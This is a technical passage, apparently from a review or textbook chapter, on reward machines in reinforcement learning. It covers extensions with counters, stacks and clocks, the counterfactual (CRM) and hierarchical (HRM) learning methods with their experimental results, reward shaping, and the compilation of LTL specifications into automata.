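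*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, by Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), shows why the agent needs to observe the machine state. An earlier tool, RMLGym, computed rewards with a program that monitored the agent's history, but the agent couldn't see the monitor's state, so the same action in the same place could earn different rewards without the agent being able to tell why. When the researchers added the monitor's state to the agent's observations, agents learned history-dependent tasks more effectively.

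Parr and Russell also paired environment states with machine states, but their machines selected most of the actions, leaving the agent fewer decisions. A reward machine selects none, so the agent must choose every action, and each additional machine state adds another copy of the environment to learn. On the 108-cell grid, the coffee errand again has 216 states, and the patrol has 432. Ordinary Q-learning on the cross-product learns about each copy separately. But because the agent knows the machine, faster methods such as counterfactual experience (CRM) can use one real step to learn about all of them.

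### What a finite machine can express

A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward function, because δᵣ can assign that function to the state. A simple reward machine can do this only if the labelling function provides enough information to determine the reward. Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that a designer who wants to reward the agent for reaching a particular place needs an event for that place.

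A reward machine can express a reward that depends on history if and only if a finite set of regular expressions is enough to determine that reward. A regular expression is a pattern built from sequence, choice and repetition. In the coffee errand, the histories that earn a reward all match one pattern: any number of steps without coffee or decorations, then coffee, then any number of steps without the office or decorations, then the office. Reward machines can therefore express tasks with loops, conditions, subtasks that can be done in any order, and safety constraints.

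A finite-state machine can't count without an upper limit. Suppose a robot must bring one cup of coffee for each person who has entered a meeting room, and the machine has ten states. The counts from 0 to 10 make eleven possibilities, so at least two of them must lead to the same state. From then on the machine rewards the same deliveries in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Adding states only raises the count at which this happens. A finite-state machine also can't express nesting of unlimited depth, as when a robot has to undo a series of steps of any length in reverse order.

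In practice, episodes usually have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many possible histories. A large enough reward machine can have a separate state for each, but the number of states can become a problem. Counting to 100 takes about 100 states, which is manageable. But if the reward depends on the exact path the robot took, ten moves in four directions already give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible paths. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested in 2018 that an external memory would remove the limit, and left it to future work.

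### Adding counters

Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, used counters as such a memory. A transition can add to or subtract from a counter, and can depend on whether the counter is zero. One of their test tasks uses a grid with special cells A and C. Each time the agent visits A, there is a 50% chance that the cell turns into B. Once the agent has seen B, it has to visit C exactly as many times as it visited A. An automaton with one counter can handle any number of visits by counting up at A and down at C.

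With two or more counters, such a machine can compute anything a Turing machine can, so it can express practically any reward rule. Bester and colleagues also proved that the automaton itself does not have to become more complex. However, the agent has to observe the counters as well as the automaton's state, and the cross-product has a copy of the environment for every combination of automaton state and counter values. Two counters that each run from 0 to 100 produce 101² = 10,201 copies for each automaton state.

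Donnelly and colleagues get a similar effect by storing variables. Their language can express a rule such as "after moving north by some distance, move south by the same distance", where the machine stores the distance of the first move. The machine can then have infinitely many states, one for each value it might store.

### Adding a stack

A stack is a more limited kind of memory, a pile of symbols that a program can add to or remove from only at the top. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds one stack to a reward machine. Each transition then also depends on the top symbol, which the transition can remove or replace with a string of symbols. These machines are more expressive than automata with one counter and less expressive than those with two.

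Their main example is a maze. The agent has to find a treasure and then return to the exit by exactly the same path in reverse. A grammar gives the allowed sequences:

S → P exit

P → up P down | down P up | left P right | right P left | treasure

Each rule for P surrounds the rest of the journey with a move and its opposite, so the first move out must match the last move back. While the agent is looking for the treasure, the machine puts each move on the stack. When the agent finds it, the machine changes state. From then on, each move has to be the opposite of the top symbol, which the machine then removes. Any other move is a failure. If the treasure is two cells up and one to the right, a successful episode looks like this:

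| Move | Stack afterwards, top first | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | searching |
| up | up, up | searching |
| right, to the treasure | right, up, up | returning |
| left | up, up | returning |
| down | up | returning |
| down, to the exit | empty | finished |

If the agent had gone down immediately after finding the treasure, it would have failed, because the top symbol was "right" and the only correct move was to go left.

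Each state of the cross-product now combines an environment state, a machine state and the stack contents. There are 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,101 possible stacks of up to ten moves, far too many for a Q-table with an entry for each. But on the way back, the correct move depends only on the top symbol, so Varricchione and colleagues also defined policies that observe just the top k symbols. With k = 1, the agent distinguishes only five cases, the four directions and an empty stack, however long the path is.

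This shortcut can lose information. In a test called PaintWorld, the stack held between one and five paint stains, and the agent had to ask for soap. A request for i units had a penalty of i/(i + 1), so one request for five units had a penalty of 0.83, while five requests for one unit each had a total penalty of 2.5. The best choice was to ask for exactly the right amount, which requires seeing how many stains there are. Of five agents that saw between one and five symbols, only the one that saw all five behaved optimally.

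The researchers show that the top k symbols are enough if the optimal values and actions are the same for all stacks that share those symbols. However, to check this, a designer has to know the environment's probabilities and solve the problem with the full stack, which the shortcut was supposed to avoid. It will often be easier to reason about the task directly, as in the maze.

### How well the stack worked

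Varricchione and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells. The agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack learned the task in all three mazes. The agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest maze, as did an agent with a counting automaton. A second counting agent, which used counterfactual experience, never learned the task.

The counting automaton is at a particular disadvantage here because it has to store the whole path as a number, with each move as a base-4 digit. If the tenth move is to the right, which is digit 3, the automaton has to add 3 × 4⁹ = 786,432 to the total. Each transition can add only a fixed amount, so it does this by adding 4 over and over. Episodes also had a real-time limit, so some of the counting agents' failures probably came from slow counting rather than slow learning.

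On Bester and colleagues' task with cells A, B and C, the agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack did about as well as the counting agent with counterfactual experience, and its results varied less between runs. It did not need the exact count, because the top symbol shows whether any visits to C remain. Agents that used plain Q-learning and saw the full stack or counter did worse. The choice between a stack and counters therefore depends on the task, as Varricchione and colleagues say, and the stack helps mainly because most of it is hidden from the agent.

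The method also worked in a continuous environment with PPO. The agent had to touch eight numbered balls, then go back through their numbers in reverse order, touching one of two other balls for each odd number and the other for each even number. On the larger of two maps, the agent that saw the top of the stack completed the task consistently from the 20th training episode. Ordinary PPO and a version with a recurrent neural network, which can learn to store information over time, never did. The recurrent agent had to discover what to store, whereas the designer had already built this into the stack, so the comparison shows how much that knowledge helps. No version of counterfactual experience exists yet for pushdown machines.

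### Events about groups of objects

An ordinary reward machine can represent some tasks only with a very large number of states. For example, an agent might have to visit all the yellow checkpoints on a grid in any order, then any blue one, and then the goal. With two yellow checkpoints, the machine needs separate states for having visited neither, only the first, only the second, or both. With six, it needs 2⁶ = 64 such states.

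*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) solves this with first-order logic, which can express "all" and "some". One transition can require that the agent has visited all yellow checkpoints, and the same machine works for any number of checkpoints. This makes the machine smaller, but it still can't count without limit or handle nesting.

To evaluate "all", the machine keeps a list of the events since it entered its current state. The agent needs this information too, so it gets an extra yes-or-no input for each relevant checkpoint. Six such inputs still have 64 combinations, so a Q-table would gain nothing, but six more inputs are a small addition to a neural network.

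Ardon and colleagues trained a neural network with PPO for each machine state. Their agents also had to learn the machine itself, and its smaller size made this considerably easier. On a task that combined blue and yellow checkpoints with a specific third one, their method found the right machine, while a method for ordinary reward machines ran out of time. Starting with the machine and policies from a task with two yellow checkpoints also helped agents learn tasks with four and six.

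### Conditions on the raw state

Every machine described so far needs a labelling function, which most standard environments don't provide. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines don't need one. Instead, each transition has a formula about the environment's state, such as x ≥ 2 ∧ x < 3. In every machine state, exactly one of the formulas on the outgoing transitions must be true for any input, so that the next transition is always determined.

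This doesn't change which histories a machine can tell apart or how large the cross-product is. In an office task with rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for visiting three places in order, the symbolic version of Q-learning and the original method for reward machines gave identical results with the same random seeds. Krug and Neider expected this, because replacing each formula with a label turns one method into the other. Both methods reached the best possible score on a grid and good but not optimal scores in continuous environments. A DQN agent that saw the last 100 states but had no machine did worse.

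The learner therefore does no extra work, but the designer has to write every event as a formula. This is easy when the state is a pair of coordinates, but it is hard to see how anyone could write a formula for "the robot is holding coffee" when the state is a camera image. Krug and Neider also have a method for learning the formulas, but somebody still has to choose their general form.

### Deadlines

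An ordinary reward machine records the order of events but not the time between them. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for stating requirements on measurements over real time, such as "whenever the cart leaves this region, it must return within one second". Researchers have recently combined this logic with reward machines in two ways.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates the formula into a machine with clocks. Each time the agent leaves the region, the machine adds an entry to a list and starts a clock for it. If the clock runs out before the agent returns, the requirement has failed. The list is part of the agent's observation, which makes the reward Markovian.

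The machine also allows for imprecise measurements. In one example, the region runs from 3 to 5 and the agent is at 3.1, near the edge. The machine assigns a weight of 0.6 to the agent being inside and 0.4 to its having left, and moves half of the 0.4 to a new entry with its own clock. By the time this clock passes the limit, half of the entry's weight has been credited as a successful return to the region, and the other half, 0.1, permanently counts as a failure. From then on, the agent can earn at most 0.09 per step instead of 0.1. A policy that achieves the highest possible return therefore always satisfies the formula.

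However, the list can grow without limit, since each new deadline may need its own entry. In the experiments, the researchers allowed 50 entries and treated any further ones as failures. They trained PPO agents in five simulated control environments, from balancing a pole to moving a robotic hand. The agents had to visit a region on one side and then one on the other, return to the centre within 30 time steps after each visit, and never go too far out. Agents with the machine satisfied the whole specification in nearly all episodes. Agents without it, which had either a recurrent network or up to 500 past observations, did much worse, especially when the task included the deadline.

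An ordinary reward machine with a 30-step timer could have expressed the same task, because the deadline was a fixed number of steps and a return to the centre satisfies all outstanding deadlines at once. The comparison did not include such a machine, so these tests don't show that the clocks were necessary. Clocks should matter more when steps vary in length or several different deadlines overlap.

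Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, keep the ordinary reward machine and use signal temporal logic to define its events. An event could be that a car has kept a safe distance for the last two seconds, or that the agent is stuck, in which case the machine can end the episode. They trained PPO agents with these machines on a grid with a key and a door, on a pole-balancing task and in simulated motorway traffic.

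In this version, the labelling function takes the agent's history as input, not just its last step. The cross-product argument no longer applies directly, because the same pair of environment and machine states can lead to different events depending on what happened a moment earlier. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend formulas that cover only a short period, and they let the agent observe how close each formula is to being true or false. This gives the agent much of the missing information but doesn't guarantee that the reward is Markovian.

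## Learning faster by showing the agent its reward machine

A robot looking for coffee may walk into the office before it has any. With ordinary Q-learning on the cross-product, the robot learns only that entering the office without coffee earns nothing. But if it has the reward machine, it can work out that the same move would have earned a reward of 1 if the robot had been carrying coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues built several learning algorithms on this idea, and others that use the reward machine to divide up the task or to add rewards for progress.

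### A Q-function for each machine state

The first of these algorithms, from 2018, was Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). The agent keeps a separate Q-function, Qᵤ, for each machine state u. After a real step from s to s′ with action a, it does the following for every machine state u, including those it is not in:

1. It looks up the state u′ that the reward machine would have moved to from u, given the events of this step.
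2. It looks up the reward r that the reward machine would have given.
3. It updates Qᵤ(s, a) ← Qᵤ(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Qᵤ′(s′, a′) − Qᵤ(s, a) ].

The maximum in the last line comes from the Q-function for u′, because the agent would use that one at the next step. The agent chooses its real actions using only the Q-function for the machine state it is actually in.

The same loop can cover several tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example with three reward machines: one for delivering coffee, one for patrolling, and one for delivering both coffee and mail. In their 2018 form these have 4, 4 and 5 states, so the agent has 13 Q-functions and updates all of them after every step. If it passes the office while on patrol, it gets better at deliveries too. When there are too many machine states to update each time, the researchers suggested updating a random subset.

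### One real step, several experiences

Counterfactual experience (CRM) came later and uses the same idea in a form that is easier to add to existing software. The agent has a single Q-function, Q(s, u, a). After each real step, it creates one experience for every machine state ū:

(s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′), s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)))

The position, the action and the next position are the real ones. The reward machine supplies the reward and the next machine state.

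Suppose the robot has no coffee and steps down from (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4). CRM creates one experience for u₀ and one for u₁:

| | Position | Machine state | Action | Reward | Next position | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | (4, 5) | u₀ | down | 0 | (4, 4) | u₀ |
| Imagined | (4, 5) | u₁ | down | 1 | (4, 4) | end |

If all Q-values start at 0, the first experience changes nothing, but the second raises the value of moving down from (4, 5) in u₁. Ordinary Q-learning can make that update only after a successful delivery. If the robot later steps down from (4, 6) to (4, 5), still without coffee, the value of that step in u₁ rises too. By the time the robot finds coffee, it may already know the way to the office. Likewise, a robot that passes the coffee again while already carrying some learns more about how to fetch it.

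When the agent stores its Q-values in a table, QRM and CRM make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM needs a separate network for each machine state, while CRM uses one network that takes the machine state as an extra input. To use CRM with an off-policy method such as DQN or DDPG, a programmer only has to add the imagined experiences to the replay buffer with the real ones.

### Why the agent still finds the best policy

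For tabular Q-learning to converge to an optimal policy, the agent has to keep trying every action in every state, the learning rate has to fall in a suitable way, and each update has to use a next state drawn with the correct probability. Only the last condition could be in doubt for CRM, because the agent was never actually in most of the states it updates.

Toro Icarte and colleagues showed that the condition holds. A robot that moves down from (4, 5) has the same chance of reaching (4, 4) whether or not it has coffee, so the position it reaches in u₀ is a fair sample of where it would have ended up in u₁. The agent calculates the rest of the imagined experience, which is the reward and the next machine state, from the reward machine's rules. Each imagined experience therefore has the probability that the cross-product assigns to it, p(s′ | s, a), and the original convergence proof for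 Q-learning applies. All the experiences from one step share the same s′, but each updates a different entry in the table, and every entry still receives fair samples.

The argument depends on the environment behaving the same way in every machine state. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, studied tasks where it doesn't. In one, an agent treats a patient by moving around a small grid of gene sites. At first, the patient's symptoms get worse with probability 0.75 at each step. Once the agent has visited certain sites in the right order, which an automaton tracks, they improve with that probability instead. Steps taken before the change follow different probabilities from steps taken after it, so the agent must not relabel the earlier steps for the later automaton state. Corazza and colleagues relabelled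 each step only for automaton states with the same environment probabilities, which restores the guarantee.

They tested this on the medical task and a traffic-light task, with 50 random seeds each. No episode could return more than 100. For Q-learning agents given the correct automaton, relabelling raised the average return over the first 100,000 steps by 3.4 points in the medical task and 16.2 in the traffic task. The gain was smaller in the medical task partly because each step updated only 2.3 automaton states on average, compared with 5.7 in the traffic task. That number was low because agents soon learned to bring about the improvement, and only one automaton state comes after it.

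After 500,000 steps, the agents that relabelled still had higher returns, at 86.1 against 83.7 in the medical task and 66.6 against 64.3 in the traffic task. An optimal policy calculated from the true probabilities scored 68.3 in the traffic task, so the agents had not yet reached the optimum there, although they are guaranteed to reach it eventually.

### One option for each transition

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) turns each transition between machine states into an option. The option for going from u to u′ can start whenever the machine is in u, and it ends when the machine changes state or the episode ends. A second learner, the selector, chooses which option to run next.

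The task of delivering both coffee and mail gives five such options: coffee first, mail first, coffee when the robot already has the mail, mail when it already has the coffee, and the office. At the start, the selector chooses between coffee and mail. Its input includes the robot's position, so it can learn to choose whichever is closer. In principle, HRM also has an option for remaining in each machine state, which makes nine. Toro Icarte and colleagues left those out of their experiments, along with options for breaking decorations, because no optimal policy needed them.

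Each option gets its own reward, which is whatever the reward machine gives plus a bonus r⁺ if the machine makes the intended transition or a penalty r⁻ if it makes a different one. The gridworld experiments used r⁺ = 1 and r⁻ = 0. When the robot walks into the office without coffee, the option for fetching coffee gets 0, while the option for delivering it gets 1 + 1 = 2, even though the robot wasn't following that option. Every real step therefore trains all the options. The selector learns only when an option ends, using the usual update for actions that last several steps.

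HRM tends to learn quickly because each option receives a reward when it completes its own stage, rather than only when the whole task succeeds. However, it can settle on a suboptimal policy because each option finishes its stage as soon as possible, regardless of how that affects later stages.

### Extra rewards calculated from the reward machine

A reward machine can also provide the potential for potential-based shaping. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, treated the reward machine as a tiny MDP in which the agent can make any event happen in a single step. Value iteration, a standard planning method, then finds the value of each machine state. It starts with v(u) = 0 everywhere and repeats this update until the values stop changing:

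v(u) ← max over σ of [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

Here σ is a set of true propositions. This requires a simple reward machine, because the calculation doesn't involve the environment at all.

For the coffee errand with γ = 0.9, the best event in u₁ is reaching the office, so v(u₁) = 1. The best event in u₀ is finding coffee, so v(u₀) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Terminal states have a value of 0. Camacho and colleagues used the negative of these values as the potential, so Φ(u₀) = −0.9 and Φ(u₁) = −1. The extra reward for a step is γΦ(u′) − Φ(u):

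| Step | Extra reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| No coffee, nothing happens | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Fetching the coffee | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Carrying coffee, nothing happens | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Delivering the coffee | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |

These rewards look badly chosen. Fetching the coffee earns less than wandering around without it, and breaking a decoration earns a large bonus. But the totals over a whole episode tell a different story:

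- If the robot breaks a decoration on its first move, it gets 0.9 and then nothing more.
- If it wanders around forever without coffee, it gets 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.81 × 0.09 + …, which also adds up to 0.9.
- If it delivers the coffee in four moves (left, right, down, down), it gets 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.729 × 2 = 1.629.

Without shaping, the three returns would be 0, 0 and 0.729. Shaping adds 0.9 to each, so their order stays the same and delivery is still best. The bonus for breaking a decoration gives the robot at once what it would otherwise have collected by carrying on. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the proof that shaping preserves this order requires a potential that doesn't change during training. The potential here meets that condition because the designer calculates it once in advance.

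Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the rise from 0.09 to 0.1 per step as an incentive to collect the coffee, but it is a weak one. A robot that fetches the coffee and then wanders forever gets 0 for the first step and 0.1 for each later one, which again comes to 0.9. The agent therefore gains nothing overall by fetching coffee until it has found out about the office. Early in training, it can also be drawn to the decorations, just as agents were drawn to the lava in the lava experiment. The designer can't fix this by giving broken decorations a worse potential, because the guarantee requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

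Another limitation is that the potential depends only on the machine state, so the robot gets 0.09 whether it walks towards the coffee or away from it. *RM-VLM* extends the method to deal with this. It calculates values for the machine states, using a smaller discount factor than the agent's because each transition takes many steps in the environment. It then extends these values to the environment's states by estimating how close the agent is to triggering a transition, so the agent can earn extra reward for approaching the coffee.

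### Results in two gridworlds

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared all of these methods in the office grid. The agent had four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four locations, all without breaking decorations. It switched to the next task after each episode. Across 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to do all four tasks optimally and far outperformed ordinary Q-learning on the cross-product. HRM learned faster than CRM at first but settled on suboptimal policies. When the agent had only the hardest task, delivering both items, CRM still outperformed Q-learning, but by less, because it could no longer use experience from one task for another.

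The second environment, the craft world, is a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, in which the agent collects raw materials and makes things from them. For example, to make a bridge it has to get iron and wood in either order and then use a factory. The longest of the ten tasks has five steps. On ten random maps, with six runs on each, the methods ranked much as they had in the office, but the gap was much larger. Rewards were so rare that Toro Icarte and colleagues called Q-learning alone "hopeless" there.

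HRM's policies look worse under some measures than others. If the best policy takes 100 steps and HRM's takes 104, HRM scores 100/104, or 0.96 of the optimum, by average reward per step. By discounted return, it scores 0.9⁴, or 0.66 of the optimum, with γ = 0.9, and only 0.41 with γ = 0.8. The 2018 experiments used discounted return, which made the hierarchical methods look worse. The later experiments used average reward per step, and HRM still scored lower than CRM.

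In the two gridworlds, shaping helped Q-learning and CRM but not HRM, and the researchers weren't sure why. The initial Q-values may explain part of the benefit. They all started at 2, to make untried actions look attractive. In the coffee errand, the true values are at most 1 without shaping and at most 2 with it, so the agent with shaping had smaller overestimates to correct.

### Results with neural networks

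The water world is a box in which coloured balls move at constant speed and bounce off the walls. The agent is also a ball and can speed up in any of four directions. Its ten tasks involve touching balls in a certain order, such as red and then green. In the strictest tasks, the agent fails if it touches a ball of any other colour. Positions and speeds are continuous, so a table can't hold a value for every state, and Toro Icarte and colleagues used double DQN, an improved version of DQN.

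On ten random maps with two runs each, CRM did best when the agent learned all ten tasks. HRM again learned faster at first but ended with worse policies. CRM also learned the best policies when the agent had only one task, touching red, green and blue in strict order. The convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks, but these results are evidence that relabelling works with them too.

QRM did about as well as CRM here, but CRM needed a larger network. QRM used a network with six layers of 64 units for each machine state, while CRM used a single network with three layers of 1,024 units. CRM's network has about 2.1 million connections between its hidden layers, and each of QRM's has about 20,000. For one task with three stages, QRM's networks are much smaller even when added together, but the ten tasks together need about 77 machine states, which brings QRM's total to about 1.6 million.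 CRM's main advantage is that it is much simpler to program.

Shaping made every method worse when the agent learned all ten water-world tasks. Camacho and colleagues had already found that shaping helped QRM in both gridworlds but not in the water world, a result they called counter-intuitive. *RECREG* (2026), which studies how to keep agents safe while they learn, tried this kind of shaping in two settings. In one, it made learning slightly unstable and led to a suboptimal policy. In the other, the agent fell back on the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward. A different shaping scheme worked well in the first setting but failed in the same way in the second. Shaping is very easy to add, but so far the only good evidence for it comes from small gridworlds.

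### What the extra updates cost

CRM and HRM save real steps by doing more computation after each one. With a table, CRM makes one update for every machine state and HRM makes one for every transition, while ordinary Q-learning makes one in total. When the agent has several tasks, this covers the reward machines for all of them. Toro Icarte and colleagues reported these average running times:

| Test | Plain cross-product | CRM | HRM |
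|---|---|---|---|
| Office world, one task (seconds) | 2.5 | 11.9 | 16.1 |
| Office world, four tasks (seconds) | 2.9 | 32.1 | 38.6 |
| Craft world, one task (minutes) | 0.9 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Craft world, ten tasks (minutes) | 1.3 | 49.2 | 62.4 |
| Water world, one task (hours) | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Water world, ten tasks (hours) | 3.1 | 23.4 | 37.1 |

With ten tasks in the craft world, CRM took about 38 times as long as the plain cross-product for the same number of steps. In the water world with one task, it took about 10% longer, because a graphics processor handled most of the extra updates in parallel.

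Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long a real step takes. A physical robot moves slowly, so a few more updates per step add little time. In a fast simulator, ordinary Q-learning could take many more steps in the same time. Alechina and Logan conclude that the plain cross-product is often enough for fairly simple tasks, and that CRM can greatly reduce the experience needed for complex tasks with many subtasks. But more steps don't always help. On one task with a simulated running robot, plain DDPG was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

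### Relabelling more than the machine state

Researchers have since applied the same idea to other information that the agent tracks for itself. *About Time* (2025) applies it to reward machines with clocks. In one task, a taxi has to pick up a passenger, visit a certain location and reach the destination within time limits. In another, an agent on a frozen lake has to move slowly and reach three places in order without falling into a hole. After each real step, the agent also learned what would have happened with other clock readings and delays. To isolate the effect of this extra learning, the researchers did not relabel the machine states. The agents still earned significantly higher returns and finished their episodes sooner.

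Changing the machine state or the clock doesn't produce any experience with a reward if the agent never gets to the right place, as when a car never reaches its parking space. Hindsight experience replay (HER) addresses this by storing a failed attempt a second time, as if the place where it ended had been the goal. The agent then learns how to reach places in general. But HER alone can't represent tasks such as reaching one object while avoiding others, so the agent needs something like a reward machine for those.

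In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) combined CRM with HER. Their agent copies each attempt once for every state of the automaton and then applies HER to each copy, so an automaton with four states turns one attempt into eight artificial ones. They trained DDPG agents to drive a simulated car around a car park, on four tasks of increasing difficulty with 20 runs each. Plain DDPG failed completely on the harder tasks. CRM worked well with larger automata but helped little when the goal was hard to find, and HER alone worked well mostly where finding the goal was the main difficulty. The combination was best or close to best on every task, and on one of the hardest, only agents trained with it learned to succeed.

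## Stating the task in temporal logic

Before an agent can use any of the faster methods for reward machines, somebody has to write the machine. The coffee errand takes only two states, but a task with more stages and exceptions can take dozens, and a mistake in one transition is easy to overlook. Some researchers therefore prefer to write a formula that describes what should happen and have a compiler turn it into a machine. They usually write the formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for specifying how computer systems should behave.

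A formula describes an outcome, whereas a hand-written reward scores individual events. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for each piece of rubbish it picks up, the robot may learn to drop rubbish so that it can pick it up again. Dropping rubbish gains it nothing if the task is "from some point on, the office stays clean". In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) also point out that people can check a trained policy directly against the formula, and that the agent can have the formula from the start and use its structure to learn.

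### What the operators mean

An LTL formula combines propositions such as "coffee" with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and with four temporal operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X a | a is true at the next step |
| F a | a is true now or at some later step |
| G a | a is true now and at every later step |
| a U b | b becomes true at some point, and a is true until then |

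Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) give short formulas for some standard test problems in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. Balancing a pole is G up, driving a car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is F G up. The reverse order, G F, means "again and again for ever", so G F charger requires a robot to keep returning to its charger.

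Formulas can also leave the order of events unspecified. For the bridge task in the craft world, where the agent can get wood and iron in either order, Camacho and colleagues write F(wood ∧ F factory) ∧ F(iron ∧ F factory).

LTL describes infinite sequences, but most training episodes end. LTLf uses the same operators for finite sequences. X a is false at the last step because no step follows it, and LTLf adds a "weak next" operator that is true there. Some formulas express less on finite sequences. For example, F G up and G F up both mean only that the pendulum is up at the last step, so both are true whether it stays up or just happens to be up when time runs out.

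### Translating a formula by hand

The formula for the coffee errand is F(coffee ∧ X F office) ∧ G ¬decoration. To turn it into an automaton, one can work out after each event what the rest of the episode still has to satisfy. Two rules are enough here:

- F a is true if a is true now, or if F a is true from the next step on.
- G a is true if a is true now and G a is true from the next step on.

Suppose the robot finds coffee. By the first rule, it must now either reach the office later, or find coffee again and then reach the office. The second option already includes the first, so the requirement simplifies to F office ∧ G ¬decoration. Once the robot reaches the office, only G ¬decoration remains. Breaking a decoration makes the formula false for good, and other events change nothing. Each different requirement becomes a state:

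| State | What remains | After coffee | After office | After decoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | F(coffee ∧ X F office) ∧ G ¬decoration | q₁ | q₀ | failed |
| q₁ | F office ∧ G ¬decoration | q₁ | q₂ | failed |
| q₂ | G ¬decoration | q₂ | q₂ | failed |

An episode satisfies the formula if and only if it ends in q₂, the state in which nothing more has to happen. The result is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a finite-state machine that only accepts or rejects a sequence.

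Logicians call this rewriting "progression". Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues used it in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (2018), before they turned to reward machines. Their agent combined progression with off-policy learning to learn several tasks at once, and it outperformed the best earlier method on random Minecraft-like maps.

The last step is to add rewards. In the construction by Camacho and colleagues, the machine gives a reward whenever the history so far satisfies the formula. With the formula above, the robot gets 1 for the delivery and an unwanted 1 for every later step on which it breaks nothing. Camacho and colleagues prevent these extra rewards by adding the clause G(coffee → G(office ↔ final)), which allows the robot to be at the office after collecting coffee only at the final step. Alechina and Logan instead give the reward when the machine enters an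 accepting state that ends the episode. If delivery ends the episode, q₀ and q₁ are exactly the two states of the hand-written machine.

### One target for many languages

LTLf can't express some conditions, such as "the robot has visited the charger an even number of times", that a machine with two states can track. Regular expressions can express this condition, and so can linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which is as expressive as DFAs but harder to read. Past LTL has operators that refer to earlier steps, so a designer can describe when a reward is due, such as when the robot is at the office, has had coffee, and has never broken a decoration.

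Camacho and colleagues proposed reward machines as a common target for these languages, so that researchers wouldn't have to develop a separate learning algorithm for each one. A compiler translates a formula in any of these languages into a DFA and then into a reward machine. Every method for reward machines, such as CRM, then works without changes. The languages they list also include parts of the robot language Golog and of TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems.

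The common target also lets designers combine languages. They can write a list of formulas, each with its own reward, and the compiled machine runs the formulas' automata in parallel and adds up the rewards. Each state of the machine is a combination of the automata's states, so two automata with four states each can produce a machine with up to 16 states.

Translating an LTLf formula into a DFA can produce a very large number of states. A compiler usually first turns the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which can be in several states at once and may be exponentially larger than the formula. The DFA then needs a state for each possible set of those states, so in the worst case its size grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. That is 256 for n = 3, 65,536 for n = 4 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5.

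Most formulas are far from the worst case. The coffee formula has ten symbols and needed four states, including failure, and Camacho and colleagues say that existing compilers work well in practice. But a short formula can create a large learning problem that its writer may not notice. A list of ten places to visit in any order, F a₁ ∧ … ∧ F a₁₀, needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. On the 108-cell grid, the cross-product would have 110,592 states, and CRM would make 1,024 updates after every step.

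### Rules from an outside authority

Someone other than the agent's designer can write the formula. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from science fiction, where an owner can fit a robot with a bolt that restricts its behaviour. In the paper's version, the agent learns its task from its own set of features of the world, while an authority observes a different set and writes rules about those in LTLf or LDLf.

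For example, a building manager may want delivery robots to stay out of the main corridor between a fire alarm and the all-clear. The robots can't detect the alarm, but the manager's system can, and it runs the automaton for the rule. A robot that observes the automaton's state and gets extra reward for following the rule can learn to take another route after an alarm.

De Giacomo and colleagues showed that, under general conditions, an agent can learn in this way to conform to the rules as much as possible. Despite its name, the restraining bolt does not make the forbidden action impossible. The rule is only part of the reward, so an agent may still break it if its own task is worth more.

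### Splitting the specification into parts

SPECTRL, a language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced in 2019, has a smaller vocabulary than LTL. A designer can ask the agent to achieve a condition, keep another true meanwhile, do one task after another, or do either of two tasks. The coffee errand becomes "achieve coffee, then achieve office, ensuring no decoration". Its compiler also produces extra rewards for partial progress, based on how close each condition is to being true.

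Its 2021 successor, DiRL, divides the learning into subtasks by turning the specification into a graph. Each node is a set of environment states, such as "at the coffee machine", and each edge is the subtask of getting from one node to another. The agent learns a separate policy for each edge and estimates how often that policy succeeds. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, then picks the route through the graph with the highest overall chance of success.

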